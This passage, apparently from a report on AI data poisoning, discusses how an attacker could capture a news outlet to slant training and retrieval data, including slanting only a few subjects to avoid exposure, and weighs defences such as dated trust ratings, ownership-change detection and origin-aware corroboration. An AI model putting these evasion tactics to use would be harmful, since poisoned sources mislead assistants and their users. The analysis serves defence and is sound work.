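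Another disadvantage of capture is that the outlet's staff know its subject. If the regional paper's new owner ordered a false story about the reservoir, a reporter could resign and tell a rival paper. The council could publish a denial, and residents could check the reservoir themselves. A hacker could change one article without buying the paper, but its editors would probably restore the page soon after they noticed.

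But a correction may come too late to keep the article out of training data. An owner could also avoid open conflict by running accurate news most of the time and slanting only a few subjects. This would be slow and expensive, but a rival would find it much harder to expose than an invented reservoir closure.

Capturing an established outlet therefore makes most sense for an attacker who cares about a subject that other sources also cover, targets assistants that avoid forums, and can control the outlet for years. A government is more likely to meet these conditions than a company selling supplements.

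### Defences that can detect capture

A fixed list of trusted domains can't protect against capture, because the attacker controls a domain on the list. Blocking forums doesn't help either, because, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov note, it wouldn't stop poison on other compromised sites. When they blocked eight user-generated sites in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they warn that this score isn't very sensitive to which sources an agent uses.

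Raters could date every rating and withdraw it when control of the site changes. A developer could then keep the Hairpin's articles from before 2018 and exclude those published after its sale in 2023. This is practical for training data if the developer knows when the crawler saved each page.

Under Kumar and Sahaym's scoring rule, a source with a long clean record could publish 19 poisoned documents in a row before losing its advantage. If a reset after a change of owner reduced the honest part of that record from 50 units to 2, the source would lose its advantage after two poisoned documents. An honest buyer who had just rescued a failing newspaper would face the same reset, so a developer might restore the old rating once reviewers had checked enough new articles.

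To respond to the capture of an outlet, someone has to notice that control has changed. Registration records show when a domain has a new owner, but they can mislead. When Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks, they found two domains that appeared to have new owners, but the original owners had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. Changes to a site's content are an even poorer signal by themselves. In LAION-400M, about 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image within months, usually for harmless reasons. Checking for both signs together leaves far fewer sites for a person to review.

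Domain records wouldn't show that an outlet had been sold if it kept its web address, or that a government was instructing its editor. Human raters can look at company registers, resignations and changes in coverage, but they can't watch every small newspaper. Software like Hanley and colleagues' could direct them to outlets whose position on a subject had suddenly changed. An outlet may change its position for good reasons, so a sudden change isn't proof of capture.

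Judging each page separately would help against paid articles and planted comments. Google already does something like this for unusual sections of websites, and Graf and colleagues suggested removing comments before filtering. Judging pages separately would do less against an owner who puts false stories in the main news section. In that case, the developer has to check the claims in the stories.

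Requiring independent corroboration is one defence against a captured outlet. Carlini and colleagues, who call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best", suggest accepting some material only if it appears on many websites. But sites copy each other. If 40 sites repeat a captured newspaper's report about a reservoir, a simple count gives 41 sources, although only one newsroom made the claim. A better system would try to trace the copies to their origin and count them as one source, so that a denial from the local council would weigh as much as all 41 pages together. It would also count sites with the same owner as one source.

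This would also make the 338 local-news sites much less useful to anyone who wanted to use their articles to create the appearance of agreement. But it could delay true stories that only one newspaper had uncovered, and many small local subjects may never get a second independent source. An assistant could still report such a story if it made clear that everything it had found came from one newspaper.
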